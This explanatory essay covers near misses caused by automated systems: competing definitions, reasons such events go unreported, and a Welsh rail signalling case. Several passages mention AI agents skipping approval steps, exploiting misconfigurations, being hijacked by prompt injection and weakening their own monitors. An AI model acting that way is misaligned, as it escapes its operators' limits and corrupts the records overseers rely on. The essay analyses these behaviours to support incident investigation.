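# Near misses caused by automated systems: why they go unnoticed and how to investigate them

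## What counts as a near miss, and when automation is its cause

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance, a safeguard or someone's intervention. For example, two aircraft pass closer than the rules allow but land safely, or a nurse rereads a label and decides not to give an injection. Aviation, rail, shipping, nuclear power and health care all collect near-miss reports to try to find weaknesses before anyone is injured. Banks also use near-miss data in risk management under the Basel II rules on operational risk, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites.

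An automated system is a machine or program that selects or carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include a signalling computer that sets routes for trains, a program that places orders on a stock exchange, and an AI agent, which is an AI model that can use software tools to carry out a task by itself. Near misses involving these systems are harder to learn about because reporting normally depends on a person who saw what happened, and a program can go wrong at night, in a fraction of a second, while its screen looks normal.

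It is unclear how much studying near misses improves safety. For *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, Woodier (2023) reviewed 125 academic articles on health care and 108 on other safety-critical industries. He also interviewed 17 patient-safety leads in the English health service and carried out 35 interviews in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. He found limited evidence that learning from near misses had made the other industries safer, and no evidence that it had improved patient safety. The usual argument for studying near misses is the common cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same causes, so removing the causes of near misses also prevents accidents. Woodier found that safety writers regularly cite this hypothesis, but that nobody has validated it for the different types of patient-safety near miss. He still thought near-miss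 data useful as one input to a wider system of safety management.

### The basic terms

A hospital's ordering software might have a fault that shifts the decimal point for one rarely used drug. The fault is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has yet followed from it. It may remain in the program for years before a doctor prescribes the drug and the software sends the pharmacy an order for ten times the right dose. If a pharmacist doubts the order and refuses to fill it, the event is a near miss. It would be an incident if the patient took the drug and fell ill. An incident is an event in which harm occurs, or an actual breach, such as a program entering a computer system that is off limits to it.

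The pharmacist's check is a barrier, which is anything that can stop a dangerous event from causing harm, such as an alarm, a person checking, or an interlock (a device that makes an unsafe step impossible, like the lock that keeps a train's doors shut while it moves). The pharmacist's refusal that morning is the recovery, which is what stopped this particular event from causing harm. Recovery can come from a person, another machine or chance. It doesn't always come from a barrier, though the two are easy to confuse. A hospital can have four barriers in place and still avoid harm only because the patient had already gone home.

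The standard picture of barriers is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model from the 1990s. Each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes, some made by people's errors and some by dormant faults, and harm follows when the holes line up. Woodier notes that later writers criticise the model as too simple for modern systems. He also records a stricter vocabulary from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, which uses "barrier" only for measures robust enough to prevent an incident and "safeguard" for those that help but are not enough alone. A tired pharmacist at the end of a shift is a safeguard under these definitions. The looser sense of "barrier", which covers both, suits the study of near misses better because the measure that prevents harm is often one that nobody would have called robust.

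### Three definitions compared

In patient safety, Woodier describes near misses as incidents that almost happened but were interrupted. He found that organisations define the term differently, and based on his own research he distinguishes near misses from incidents by whether events reach the patient. If a patient swallows a tenfold dose and tolerates it, the event is an incident even though it caused no harm. This distinction is practical because a ward can establish at once whether a patient received a drug, while harm may take weeks to show. However, it puts harmless errors that reach the patient in the same category as fatal ones.

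The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which are based on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An "AI incident" is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an "AI hazard" is the same, except that the system "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

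Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards rather than incidents because no harm occurred. This gives two different things the same label. If the ordering software uses AI, the decimal fault that has not yet produced an order is an AI hazard, and so is the tenfold order that the pharmacist caught. A count of hazards in a collection built on these definitions therefore doesn't show how often harm was narrowly avoided. The wide category does make reporting easier, because whoever files the report doesn't have to show that an event came close to harm, or even that an event occurred.

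A newer definition, from the United States, does not mention harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" and an "SI control near-miss". The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued it in October 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", but an SI control near-miss does not require superhuman ability. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces in full, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", and gives the new term the old one's statutory meaning.

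A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether those limits define the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies state that a breach of control is an incident whether or not it affects anyone outside. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the two terms to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, whether or not using them is voluntary.

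The three schemes diverge when applied to the same case. Suppose the hospital's ordering software is an AI agent that is allowed to draft orders but must wait for a doctor to approve each one, and it drafts the tenfold dose.

| What happens | Patient safety | OECD | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor approves the order without noticing; the pharmacist refuses it | Near miss | AI hazard | Neither term applies |
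| The agent tries to skip the approval step; an access control blocks it | Near miss | AI hazard | Control near-miss |
| The agent skips the approval step; the pharmacist refuses the order | Near miss | AI hazard | Control incident |
| The agent skips the approval step; the patient takes the dose and is unharmed | Incident | AI hazard | Control incident |
| The agent skips the approval step; the patient takes the dose and falls ill | Incident | AI incident | Control incident |

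When the agent skips approval and the pharmacist refuses the order, the event counts as a near miss, a hazard or an incident, depending on who keeps the record. Totals from collections that use different definitions are therefore not comparable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an open question.

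The US definition is useful for studying automated systems because an agent's logs can often show whether it got past a control, while they may not record harm outside the system. But the definition leaves out malfunctions in which an agent stays within its permissions but, for example, gives the wrong dose. Most failures of signalling computers and infusion pumps are of this kind.

### When automation is the cause

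An automated near miss is a near miss whose danger arose from what an automated system did or silently failed to do. The presence of a machine is not enough. The OECD's wording is too broad to help here because it covers harm from the "use" of an AI system. Perset and Aranda extend use to unintentional misuse, so a clerk's typing error can count as an AI hazard. Finding out what machines do wrong requires separating four situations.

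Automation most clearly causes a near miss when it takes a wrong action. For example, a trading program sends buy orders when its rules call for selling, and the exchange's price limits reject them.

In a silent failure, the system raises no alarm and its display or output looks normal. For example, a bedside monitor keeps showing the last good reading after its sensor has come loose, and a visitor happens to remark that the patient looks grey. The nurses see nothing odd on the monitor because the screen does not change when it should.

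Sometimes every part works as designed, but the parts clash. For example, a driver swerves around a cyclist, and the car's lane-keeping system detects a drift out of lane and pulls the wheel back. Clashes can also occur between machines, and Perset and Aranda expressly include interactions between two or more AI systems. Clashes are hard to investigate because an engineer who examines either part alone will find no fault in it.

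In the last kind of near miss, a person makes a mistake and the automation carries out the order as given. For example, a doctor means 5 milligrams but types 50, and the pump delivers at the higher rate until a nurse stops it. The cause is human error, so this is not an automated near miss, unlike wrong actions, silent failures and clashes.

In most cases, a near miss is automated if the danger would not have arisen had the system acted as its operators intended. "Intended" refers to the behaviour that operators wanted from the system in the situation that arose, which may differ from the specification. The lane-keeping system met its specification, but nobody wanted it to steer towards a cyclist. The word does not refer to the result that a person hoped for from a mistaken order, because then every typing mistake would count as the machine's fault. The doctor hoped for 5 milligrams, but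 the hospital wanted the pump to deliver the dose that staff enter, and it did.

A near miss is harder to classify when a person makes an error and software then repeats it. For example, a pharmacist updates the dose table in the ordering software and enters one figure in the wrong unit. Overnight, the software applies that figure to several thousand orders, and a colleague spots the problem before the morning round. By the test, this is a human near miss, because the software was working as the hospital wanted when the danger arose.

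The software increased the scale of this near miss but did not cause it. A pharmacist who copied the wrong figure out by hand would have reached perhaps a dozen orders before someone queried one, so a good record of the event would give the number of orders. But if a near miss counted as automated whenever the danger would not have arisen without the software, nearly every near miss would count in a workplace that uses software for everything. The label would then no longer help an investigator decide where to look. Here the place to look is the step at which one person could change thousands of doses without anyone else checking.

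Small changes in the facts would reverse the answer. If the hospital had set the software to reject figures outside a safe range, and the software had accepted this one anyway, the system would not have been acting as intended, and the near miss would be automated. The same would be true if the pharmacist had changed the figure for one ward and the software had applied it to all of them. An investigator therefore needs to know what limits the operators had set and what the system did with them, and can't learn this from the pharmacist's confession alone.

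It is also unclear whether the night's work counts as one near miss or several thousand. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a failure that recurs or affects many people. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already provide for combining incidents that share a root cause. Recording one near miss with several thousand exposures seems more useful, because a single correction would have prevented them all.

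Automation can also be fairly clearly the cause of an event when a human mistake contributed to it. NIST, NSA and CISA include among possible control incidents an agent's exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". In such a case, someone may have left a gap in the network settings, but nobody told the agent to use it. If the agent had kept to its task, the gap would have remained a hazard. In the dose table case, by contrast, the software was following an instruction that contained the human error.

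The test and the US definition classify prompt injection differently. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. Under the test, the near miss is automated, because the operators never intended the agent to take orders from a web page. The agencies' choice is reasonable because they distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. A laboratory that wants to know whether its agent strays on its own also has good reason to exclude hijacked agents.

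The exclusion is less convenient for everyone else. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls it a blind spot for the organisations that such agents might damage. He has a commercial interest in this view, but there is another reason to agree with him. The exclusion is hard to apply when someone first records a near miss, because nobody may know yet whether an attacker was involved.

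### Automation as barrier

Automation also prevents harm, and in many industries that is its main purpose. Woodier points out that the more effective controls don't rely on a human to act. An interlock, for example, won't fail because an operator is tired. When an exchange's price limits reject a trading program's mistaken orders, one machine causes the near miss and another stops it, quite possibly without anyone learning of either. A human causes the near miss when the pump's dose limit rejects the doctor's 50 milligrams, and only the recovery is automated. If staff record only that "the system was involved", these cases can't be told apart, and a hospital that counts such records might conclude that its best safeguard is its most dangerous device.

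When an automated barrier fails, the classification of the near miss depends on whether the barrier was meant to prevent the danger or to catch it after it had arisen. For example, an air traffic controller clears two aircraft onto the same runway, the conflict alarm stays silent because of a fault, and one of the pilots sees the other aircraft in time. The danger would have arisen even with a working alarm, so the near miss is human, and the failed alarm is a hazard that deserves its own entry. In another case, a hospital relies on software to remind doctors of a blood test that a certain drug requires. The reminders stop, no one gets a warning, and patients go untested until a doctor happens to check. Those patients would not have been in danger if the software had worked, so the near miss is automated.

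### How a conventional reporting system works

Reporting begins when a witness, such as the pharmacist who refused the tenfold dose, fills in a form describing what happened, where and when, what could have followed, and what stopped it. In some industries this is entirely voluntary. In aviation, according to Woodier, a European regulation lists the occurrences that people must report, including near collisions, and also requires a voluntary channel. The regulation also governed British practice when he wrote. A safety manager or regulator then reviews the form, judges how serious the outcome could have been, and either sends the event for investigation or adds it to a pool of reports that analysts search for patterns. Investigators interview those involved, look for the weaknesses behind the event, and recommend a corrective action, such as a clearer label, a software change or a second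 check. Ideally, someone later confirms that the change was made and tells the person who filed the form. This whole process depends on what safety specialists call a just culture, in which staff can admit honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless ones.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends much the same for organisations that deploy AI: easy channels for reporting near misses, protection for those who report them, and a routine for turning the reports into new tests, interface changes and guidance for operators. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI. Even a good form helps only with the last step, filing the report. Someone must first notice the event, recognise it as a near miss and trace it to its source. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has a similar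 sequence for AI harms, from detection through attribution and recording to disclosure, and an event that drops out at any step never reaches a reviewer.

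## How automated near misses differ from human ones

Some events are lost at every step before a report is filed, and the losses compound. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each figure is the chance that an event gets through a step, given that it got through the previous one.

| Step | Human near miss | Automated near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the event | 0.8 | 0.4 |
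| Someone recognises it as a near miss | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Someone traces it to its source | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Someone files a report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four steps | about 25% | 5% |

If a hospital had 1,000 near misses of each kind in a year, its safety office would receive about 250 reports of human near misses and 50 of automated ones. An analyst who relied only on these reports would conclude that people cause five times as many near misses as machines. Staff in this example are equally willing to report both kinds, so a campaign that raised the filing rate from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase both totals by half and leave the ratio at five to one.

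Tracing a near miss to the wrong cause does further damage, because staff may still report it as something else. Of the 1,000 automated near misses, staff notice 400, recognise 200 and trace 100 to the machine. If they blame the other 100 on a colleague's mistake and report half of those, 50 automated near misses are recorded as human errors, the same number as are recorded correctly.

All this follows only if the chances differ in this way. There are six reasons to think they do, and each has a serious objection.

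### A machine files no report unless someone builds it to

A nurse who picks up the wrong syringe knows which one she meant to pick up, so once she reads the label she can notice the mistake and report both what she intended and what she did. A program usually contains no separate statement of what the hospital wanted in a situation the designers didn't foresee. The designers might be able to supply one, but they are rarely there when the program goes wrong. Someone therefore has to build a check that compares the program's output with the intention and sends a message when they differ.

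Long before AI agents existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with such checks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants and flight decks. Her main irony is that a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial, because designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. One remaining task is to check that the automation is working. An alarm can do part of this, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

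A check can also contain the same mistake it is meant to catch. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures in an AI personal assistant that Wu designed and runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. One component looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else, so the component ran for five days without the filtering the file should have provided. Every test passed because the tests set up their own files based on the same wrong assumption about where the file was kept. Wu also found 67 checks that had checked nothing for months because they were running on empty text.

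People often fail to notice their own errors too. A doctor who wrongly believes that 50 milligrams is the right dose won't report an error, because she ordered what she intended to order. A dose limit in an infusion pump would flag that order every time, whereas a tired colleague might miss it. Human reporters therefore have an advantage only with slips, where people do something other than what they intended. That advantage is greatest when operators can't easily express what they want from the machine as a written rule.

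### Failures can be silent

Bainbridge noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against its effects. Suppose a tank springs a leak and a controller opens the inlet valve to hold the water level steady. The gauge stays on target while the valve opens further and further. Once the valve is fully open, the level drops, and the operator learns of the leak with little time left to act.

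Trying to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Operators also don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a tendency that later experiments on automation complacency have measured. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals, but she pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

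*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) is the standard account of what happens next in aviation. It draws on simulator studies, surveys, reports of events in service, and conversations with pilots and instructors. An automation surprise occurs when the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. It begins when the crew are wrong about what the system will do, perhaps because they pressed the right button in the wrong mode, or because the system changed mode by itself. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew do not fully understand how it works, and the cockpit gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

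Woods and Sarter found that when crews misunderstood what the automation was doing, they generally discovered it from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. Crews therefore notice the problem late, when little time may remain for recovery. They may never notice a misunderstanding that doesn't affect the aircraft's path that day, although the same misunderstanding could be dangerous on another flight.

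Systems built on language models can hide a failure more thoroughly, because they may turn an error into a plausible message. In one of Wu's cases, a fault stored a web server's error page in place of news. The assistant's model then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) and sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

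Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone found them. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of them, while the automated tests caught almost none. These figures come from one system and cover only failures that were silent for a time and later found, so they can't show how often failures are silent. Wu classified the failures with Claude, an AI model that also helped to build the system and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification.

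*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* gives another reason why silent failures might become harder to catch over time. When an AI system is usually right and rarely fails severely, people come to rely on it more than its reliability justifies, and they check it less. The article calls this gap between reliance and reliability "calibration debt". It proposes the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

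Designers can make automated failures less silent, but this brings more false alarms. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and to monitor for unusual movements as well as wrong values. The controller on the leaking tank, for example, could display how far it had opened the valve. Woods and Sarter compare automation with a good human crew, in which the pilot who is flying would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold steady. But they also warn that alarms triggered by a simple threshold often come too early or too late, and that a signal for every automatic action would soon become a nuisance.

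### Events can be too fast to see

A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and more quickly. Bainbridge concluded that operators cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. That judgement is questionable if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. Some market events begin and end too quickly for anyone to watch.

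NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, participants warned that failures of AI agents, too, may unfold faster than human responders can react.

However, people can still read about an event that happened too fast to watch. An event that lasts three milliseconds can leave as full a record as one that lasts an hour. Many automated failures are also slow. Some of Wu's lasted for weeks, and pilots told Woods and Sarter that changes can creep in unless you stare at the display. A slow drift is easy to miss because no single moment looks wrong. So speed taken alone is probably the weakest of the six differences. It becomes a problem when nobody has a reason to look at the record later, which is usually the case when a second machine has stopped the failure.

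### People correct the machine as part of normal work

Pilots and airlines adapt to awkward automation. Woods and Sarter heard about policies against using certain functions, recipes for getting round others, and warnings that pilots passed on to colleagues. One training manager told them that the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Woods and Sarter concluded that poor design has so few bad consequences because people's expertise makes up for it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, likewise treats human variability as an asset without which few of the usual safety measures would work.

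This expertise prevents accidents, but it also removes the evidence that one nearly happened. A pilot who takes over and levels the aircraft by hand has recovered from a near miss, but may consider it a normal part of flying. If every pilot on the fleet knows that a certain mode behaves oddly on descent, nobody sees a reason to report it again. People complete the first step in the reporting chain by noticing the event, but miss the second because they don't recognise it as a near miss.

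One good objection is that people also correct each other all day without filing reports, as when a pharmacist rings a doctor about an unclear prescription. Another is that if every correction of a machine counted as a near miss, the safety office would receive more reports than it could handle. A driver who nudges the steering wheel against a lane-keeping system, for example, usually faces no danger.

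The second objection shows that a correction deserves a report only if harm could have followed without it. For the rest, an automatic count is enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that organisations track how often reviewers override an AI system or pass a case to someone senior, and how good those overrides are. It also cautions that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the system may be very good, or the reviewers may no longer be checking its output.

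A doctor who gets a call from a pharmacist about an error in her prescription may write the next one more carefully. But ordering software will keep producing the same bad order, however many times pharmacists correct it by hand, until someone changes the program or its settings.

### One fault repeats wherever the same software runs

A person's slip usually affects one task. A fault in software can act whenever the same conditions arise, at every site with the same version. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault in the ordering software acts 200 times before anyone corrects it. Each time, the bad order has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the last barrier and harming a patient. The chance that the barrier stops all 200 is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

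1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

A person who made the same error once would have a 0.5% chance of causing harm. Early reports are valuable because an automated system repeats the error. If someone corrected the fault after 20 bad orders, the chance of harm would be only about 10%.

But repetition should also make a fault easier to discover. If each of those first 20 orders independently had the 5% chance of leading to a report shown in the table, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The safety office would probably hear of the fault before any patient was harmed, and by the 200th order a report would be almost certain.

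This argument is weakest where it assumes independence. A wrong order that looks normal on one nurse's screen looks normal on every nurse's screen, so staff who miss the first one will tend to miss the twentieth. The barrier may not act independently on each order either. Suppose that a pharmacy uses a fixed rule that catches either all orders of this kind or none, and that there is a 0.5% chance that it catches none. The chance of any harm then falls from 63% to 0.5%, but if the rule fails, all 200 patients are harmed. The average number of patients harmed is one in both versions. Real barriers lie somewhere between the two, so the 63% figure illustrates the mechanism and should not be used as an estimate.

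Wu's study offers some evidence of repetition, though within a single system. The same pattern, an error signal that never reached a person in a usable form, appeared at least 28 times in the 22 cases. Some of the causes were bad programming habits that had spread by copying from one job to another. The repetition also made these habits easier to find, because one scanner could search all the code for the same habit, which no one can do for the slips of a hospital's nurses. Human errors sometimes spread too, for instance when a whole intake of trainees learns the wrong procedure, but an update rarely corrects them overnight.

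### The evidence is in several hands, and the system may not repeat itself

Most of the evidence of a nurse's mistake is on the ward. After an AI agent makes a mistake, the organisation that uses it knows what happened to its patients or customers, but others may hold the technical records that explain why. ExecutiveGov, another government technology site, reports that the NIST workshop named model providers, cloud companies, resellers and other vendors as parties that may control these records. According to the TechRadar article, when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor typically has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of the systems that the agent entered.

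Practitioners regard monitoring deployed AI systems as an unsolved problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on views that NIST staff gathered at three workshops in 2025 and on their review of 87 papers. The challenges it lists include logging across distributed infrastructure and a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents.

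The cause may also be an interaction between systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) describe pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, without any explicit agreement. They criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents because it assumed, at the time, one system, one occurrence and one cause, which doesn't fit incidents that arise from several programs interacting.

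When the evidence is scattered, people tend to blame the person closest to the event. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes this in aviation, industry, transport and medicine. Those involved say that an unreliable person undermined a system that otherwise worked as designed, and the search for causes tends to stop there. Woods and Sarter heard the same from designers, who said the equipment had "performed as designed" and the crew had behaved erratically. Bainbridge found few published figures on designers' errors. People who had collected such data were reluctant to release them, partly because some types of error are reported more readily than others and people may disagree about where an error began.

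Woods and Sarter argue that failures always have several contributors, each necessary and none sufficient alone, and that the problem is how people and automation work together, so they would not want investigators simply to blame the machine instead of a person. Their argument is a fair criticism of any form with a single box for the cause. The test for an automated near miss is consistent with it, because the test identifies one necessary contributor without ruling out others.

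Running the system again may not show whether a reported failure happened. Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. An engineer who repeats the agent's task without a problem has therefore not shown that the customer's complaint was wrong.

An AI agent can respond differently to the same inputs, which makes it harder to study than simpler software but not harder than a person. An investigator who has the original inputs and the same version of the model can replay the situation many times and see how often it goes wrong, which is impossible with human staff. Evidence can be divided among organizations even when no machine is involved, since an accident on a hospital ward may involve a drug company and a staffing agency. AI agents seem to differ in that the user may hold no record of why the agent acted and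 may have no right to ask for one.

### Would machine records make near misses easier to find?

Automated near misses should arguably be easier to find than human ones. A person's lapse leaves no trace unless someone saw it or admits to it, and admitting it can end a career. A machine can store every order, sensor reading and command, so an analyst could search all of those records without relying on anyone to witness or report the lapse.

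*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them a generative AI system was the agent that acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. The rest became public without confirmed harm, but not all of them are near misses, because the registry allows for missing information about outcomes. It also can't show how many events were never disclosed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, finds that data on agent failures, contained or not, remain scarce. According to the report, the public mostly hears about dramatic cases, and nobody collects the subtler ones that organisations find internally.

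A system can also store a record without anyone noticing what it contains. In Wu's case of the missing file, the component logged that it was running without the filter, but nobody read the entry. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data, which means only that the data exist somewhere, from observability, which depends on how much work it takes to get meaning out of them. All the data in a log of ten million lines can be available, but extracting meaning from them can take so much work that the log is almost unobservable.

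The largest AI companies keep extensive records but have been slow to find or disclose even actual breaches. According to the TechRadar article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google needed about four months to confirm one. Only the first figure clearly measures how long detection took, since a company may know of an event well before it confirms or announces it. Still, a near miss gives outsiders less reason to complain than a breach does, so companies are unlikely to find near misses faster.

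The optimistic view can be right only if the records contain the necessary information. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, recommends logging the versions of the system and model, the task, what the system observed, the actions it proposed and those it carried out, who or what authorised them, human corrections, timing and outcome. Proposed actions matter especially for near misses, because a log of only completed actions omits any order that an interlock blocked.

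The organisation would also have to keep those records long enough, and store them where the system they describe cannot access them. The TechRadar article notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends relying on logs from the systems that receive an agent's actions. MeriTalk reports, however, that participants in the NIST workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

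Someone would then have to know what to search for. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) observes that agent failures often show up as missing evidence rather than explicit errors. For example, an agent reserves capacity on another company's network, then changes its plan, and no record shows whether it released the reservation. A search for error messages would find nothing, so an analyst would need a list of the records a correct run should produce, which again requires someone to have written down what the operators intended.

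Finally, someone would have to report what the search found. With an automated system, the mistake to be admitted may belong to the engineer who configured it, the manager who bought it or the vendor who hopes to sell more, rather than to a person at the scene. These more distant people and companies may have more to lose by admitting a mistake, and better lawyers to advise them.

The invented figures in the table show how much reporting depends on these later conditions. If perfect records raised the chance of noticing an automated near miss from 0.4 to 1 and changed nothing else, the share of these near misses that led to a report would rise from 5% to 12.5%, which is half the human rate. To match the human rate, the chances of recognising, tracing and filing would also each have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.63. That seems achievable for an infusion pump with a written dose limit, in a hospital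 that owns the logs and employs someone to read them. It is much less likely for a vendor's hosted agent that runs on another company's model and works in a third company's systems.

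## Case investigations in aviation and rail

Only real cases can show why events drop out of the reporting chain. The fullest accounts come from official accident investigators, who can spend years on one event, question everyone involved and take the equipment apart. In Wales, trains ran without seven speed restrictions that the signallers' screen showed as in force. An Australian airline crew noticed a fault and reported it, but nobody recognised the danger. An Indonesian crew struggled with a dangerous fault and left an incomplete record of it, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

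### The Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have not needed trackside signals since 2011. A control centre at Machynlleth uses radio to send each train its speed limit and how far it may go. The driver reads the speed limit on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. In October 2017 the coastal line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's official investigator, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how trains came to run without these restrictions.

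One computer at Machynlleth, the radio block centre, composes the messages to trains. Another, called GEST, sends it the temporary restrictions that signallers type in, and shows the signallers which restrictions the radio block centre is holding. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself. Its designers had programmed it to do so whenever it detected conflicting permissions, and it was restarting 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, so GEST should have sent them again.

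GEST did not send them because one part of its program, the "Operation thread", had stopped. The same part also carried information from the radio block centre back to the signallers' screen. Without new information, the screen kept showing what it had shown before the restart, with green flags on all seven restrictions.

The signallers followed their procedure, which was to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list, and the two matched. GEST should have disabled the button for resuming service if the data were inconsistent, but the fault had also enabled the button. Trains were moving again at about 23:19.

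Two clues could have revealed the fault. After a normal restart, the flags disappear and then return one by one as the restrictions load. With the thread stopped, they all reappear together, already green, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch them return. The second clue was an "unknown exception" message, which would have appeared briefly on a terminal in a normally unstaffed equipment room. RAIB doubts that staff would have understood it, because neither their training nor the user manual covered such messages.

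The next morning, three trains travelled over the affected line and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), the fourth train's driver mentioned to the signaller that the speed limit on his display did not reflect temporary restrictions. A technician then found that no train on the Cambrian lines was receiving them.

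RAIB calls this an incident, but it is a near miss under the usual definition because nobody was hurt. A silent failure caused it. The driver of the fourth train reported the problem after his train had passed through the restriction, so that train avoided harm by chance, but his report protected the trains behind it.

For nearly eleven hours, reporting failed at the first step, which is noticing the problem. It is less clear why three drivers said nothing. The rules required them to read weekly notices listing the restrictions and to report any that the display left out. They may have missed the omission, or noticed it and not reported it. RAIB observes that staff rely heavily on the speed shown in the cab, and that this may override what they remember from the notices. It made no recommendation about the drivers, because the signalling was supposed to be safe without relying on their memory.

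Even a prompt report would have been hard to classify. The rail industry's standard form for recording signalling failures had included a template for this type of signalling since 2008. The template's list of failure types was blank because the industry had too little experience to fill it in, and a new standard copied the blank template in 2016. Network Rail, which owns the line, instead recorded defects in a more detailed local system.

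Staff then destroyed some of the best evidence while trying to get the trains running. After several resets had failed, a support engineer advised the technician to delete the contents of GEST's database and re-enter every restriction by hand. Normal service resumed at 15:50, but the suspect database was gone and new entries had overwritten the server's event log. Nobody had told either of them what to save. They kept another log but not these records, because such data had never been useful before.

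The investigators therefore had to reconstruct the failure. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had by then become part of Hitachi STS, whose engineers built a replica of the Machynlleth system in a laboratory in France. When they stopped the Operation thread, the replica behaved as the real system had. Its data links stayed up, so no alarm sounded, and it kept displaying the old restrictions. Every other failure they tried would have left an alert or a log entry that was missing from the real records.

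They then looked for something that could stop the thread, and found that a corrupted database entry would stop it. A test the technician had improvised on the day supported this explanation. He had restarted a backup server that held a copy of the suspect database, and it displayed the same "unknown exception" message that engineers later saw on the replica. Because data was lost, RAIB calls corruption only the probable cause and does not rule out others, such as electromagnetic interference.

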